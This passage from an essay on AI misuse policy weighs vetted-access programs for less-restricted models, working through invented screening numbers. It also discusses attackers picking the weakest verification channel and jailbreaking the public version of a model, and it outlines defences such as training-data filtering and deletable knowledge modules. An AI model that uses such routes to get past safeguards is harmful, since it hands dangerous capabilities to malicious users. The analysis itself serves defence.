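Filtering denies the knowledge to everyone, including people who would use it for defence. In 2026 the largest developers also tried limiting access to users they had checked. OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, and Anthropic released one model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic listed "trusted access programs" among its measures against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic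 AI risks to humanity*.

By the inequality in the first section, if vetting lowers the share of users who mean harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, an answer can be about 100 times as dangerous before it does more harm than good. But people who mean harm have a strong reason to apply for the less restricted version. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants means harm, and the company turns away 90% of these and 5% of the honest ones. About 1 in 940 approved users would mean harm, which is slightly worse than the 1 in 1,000 among ordinary users. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company needs to know what share of applicants mean harm, as well as how good its checks are.

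Attackers can also look for the weakest check. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its customer verification varies with how customers get access to its models, and that this may limit its ability to keep out malicious ones. If a company stops 95% of malicious applicants through one channel, 90% through another and 50% through a third, an attacker who knows this will use the third, which makes the average of 78% irrelevant. A company could test each channel with fake applicants, as it could test its hiring.

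If two versions of a model differ only in their safeguards, someone who gets past the stricter ones reaches the same knowledge as a vetted user. Developers could avoid this in at least two ways. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model's training data and then letting trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material, since a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep in the other. With either approach, a jailbreak of the public version would reveal much less. But a vetted user could still misuse the knowledge or sell their access, as the executive at Trenchant sold his employer's tools.
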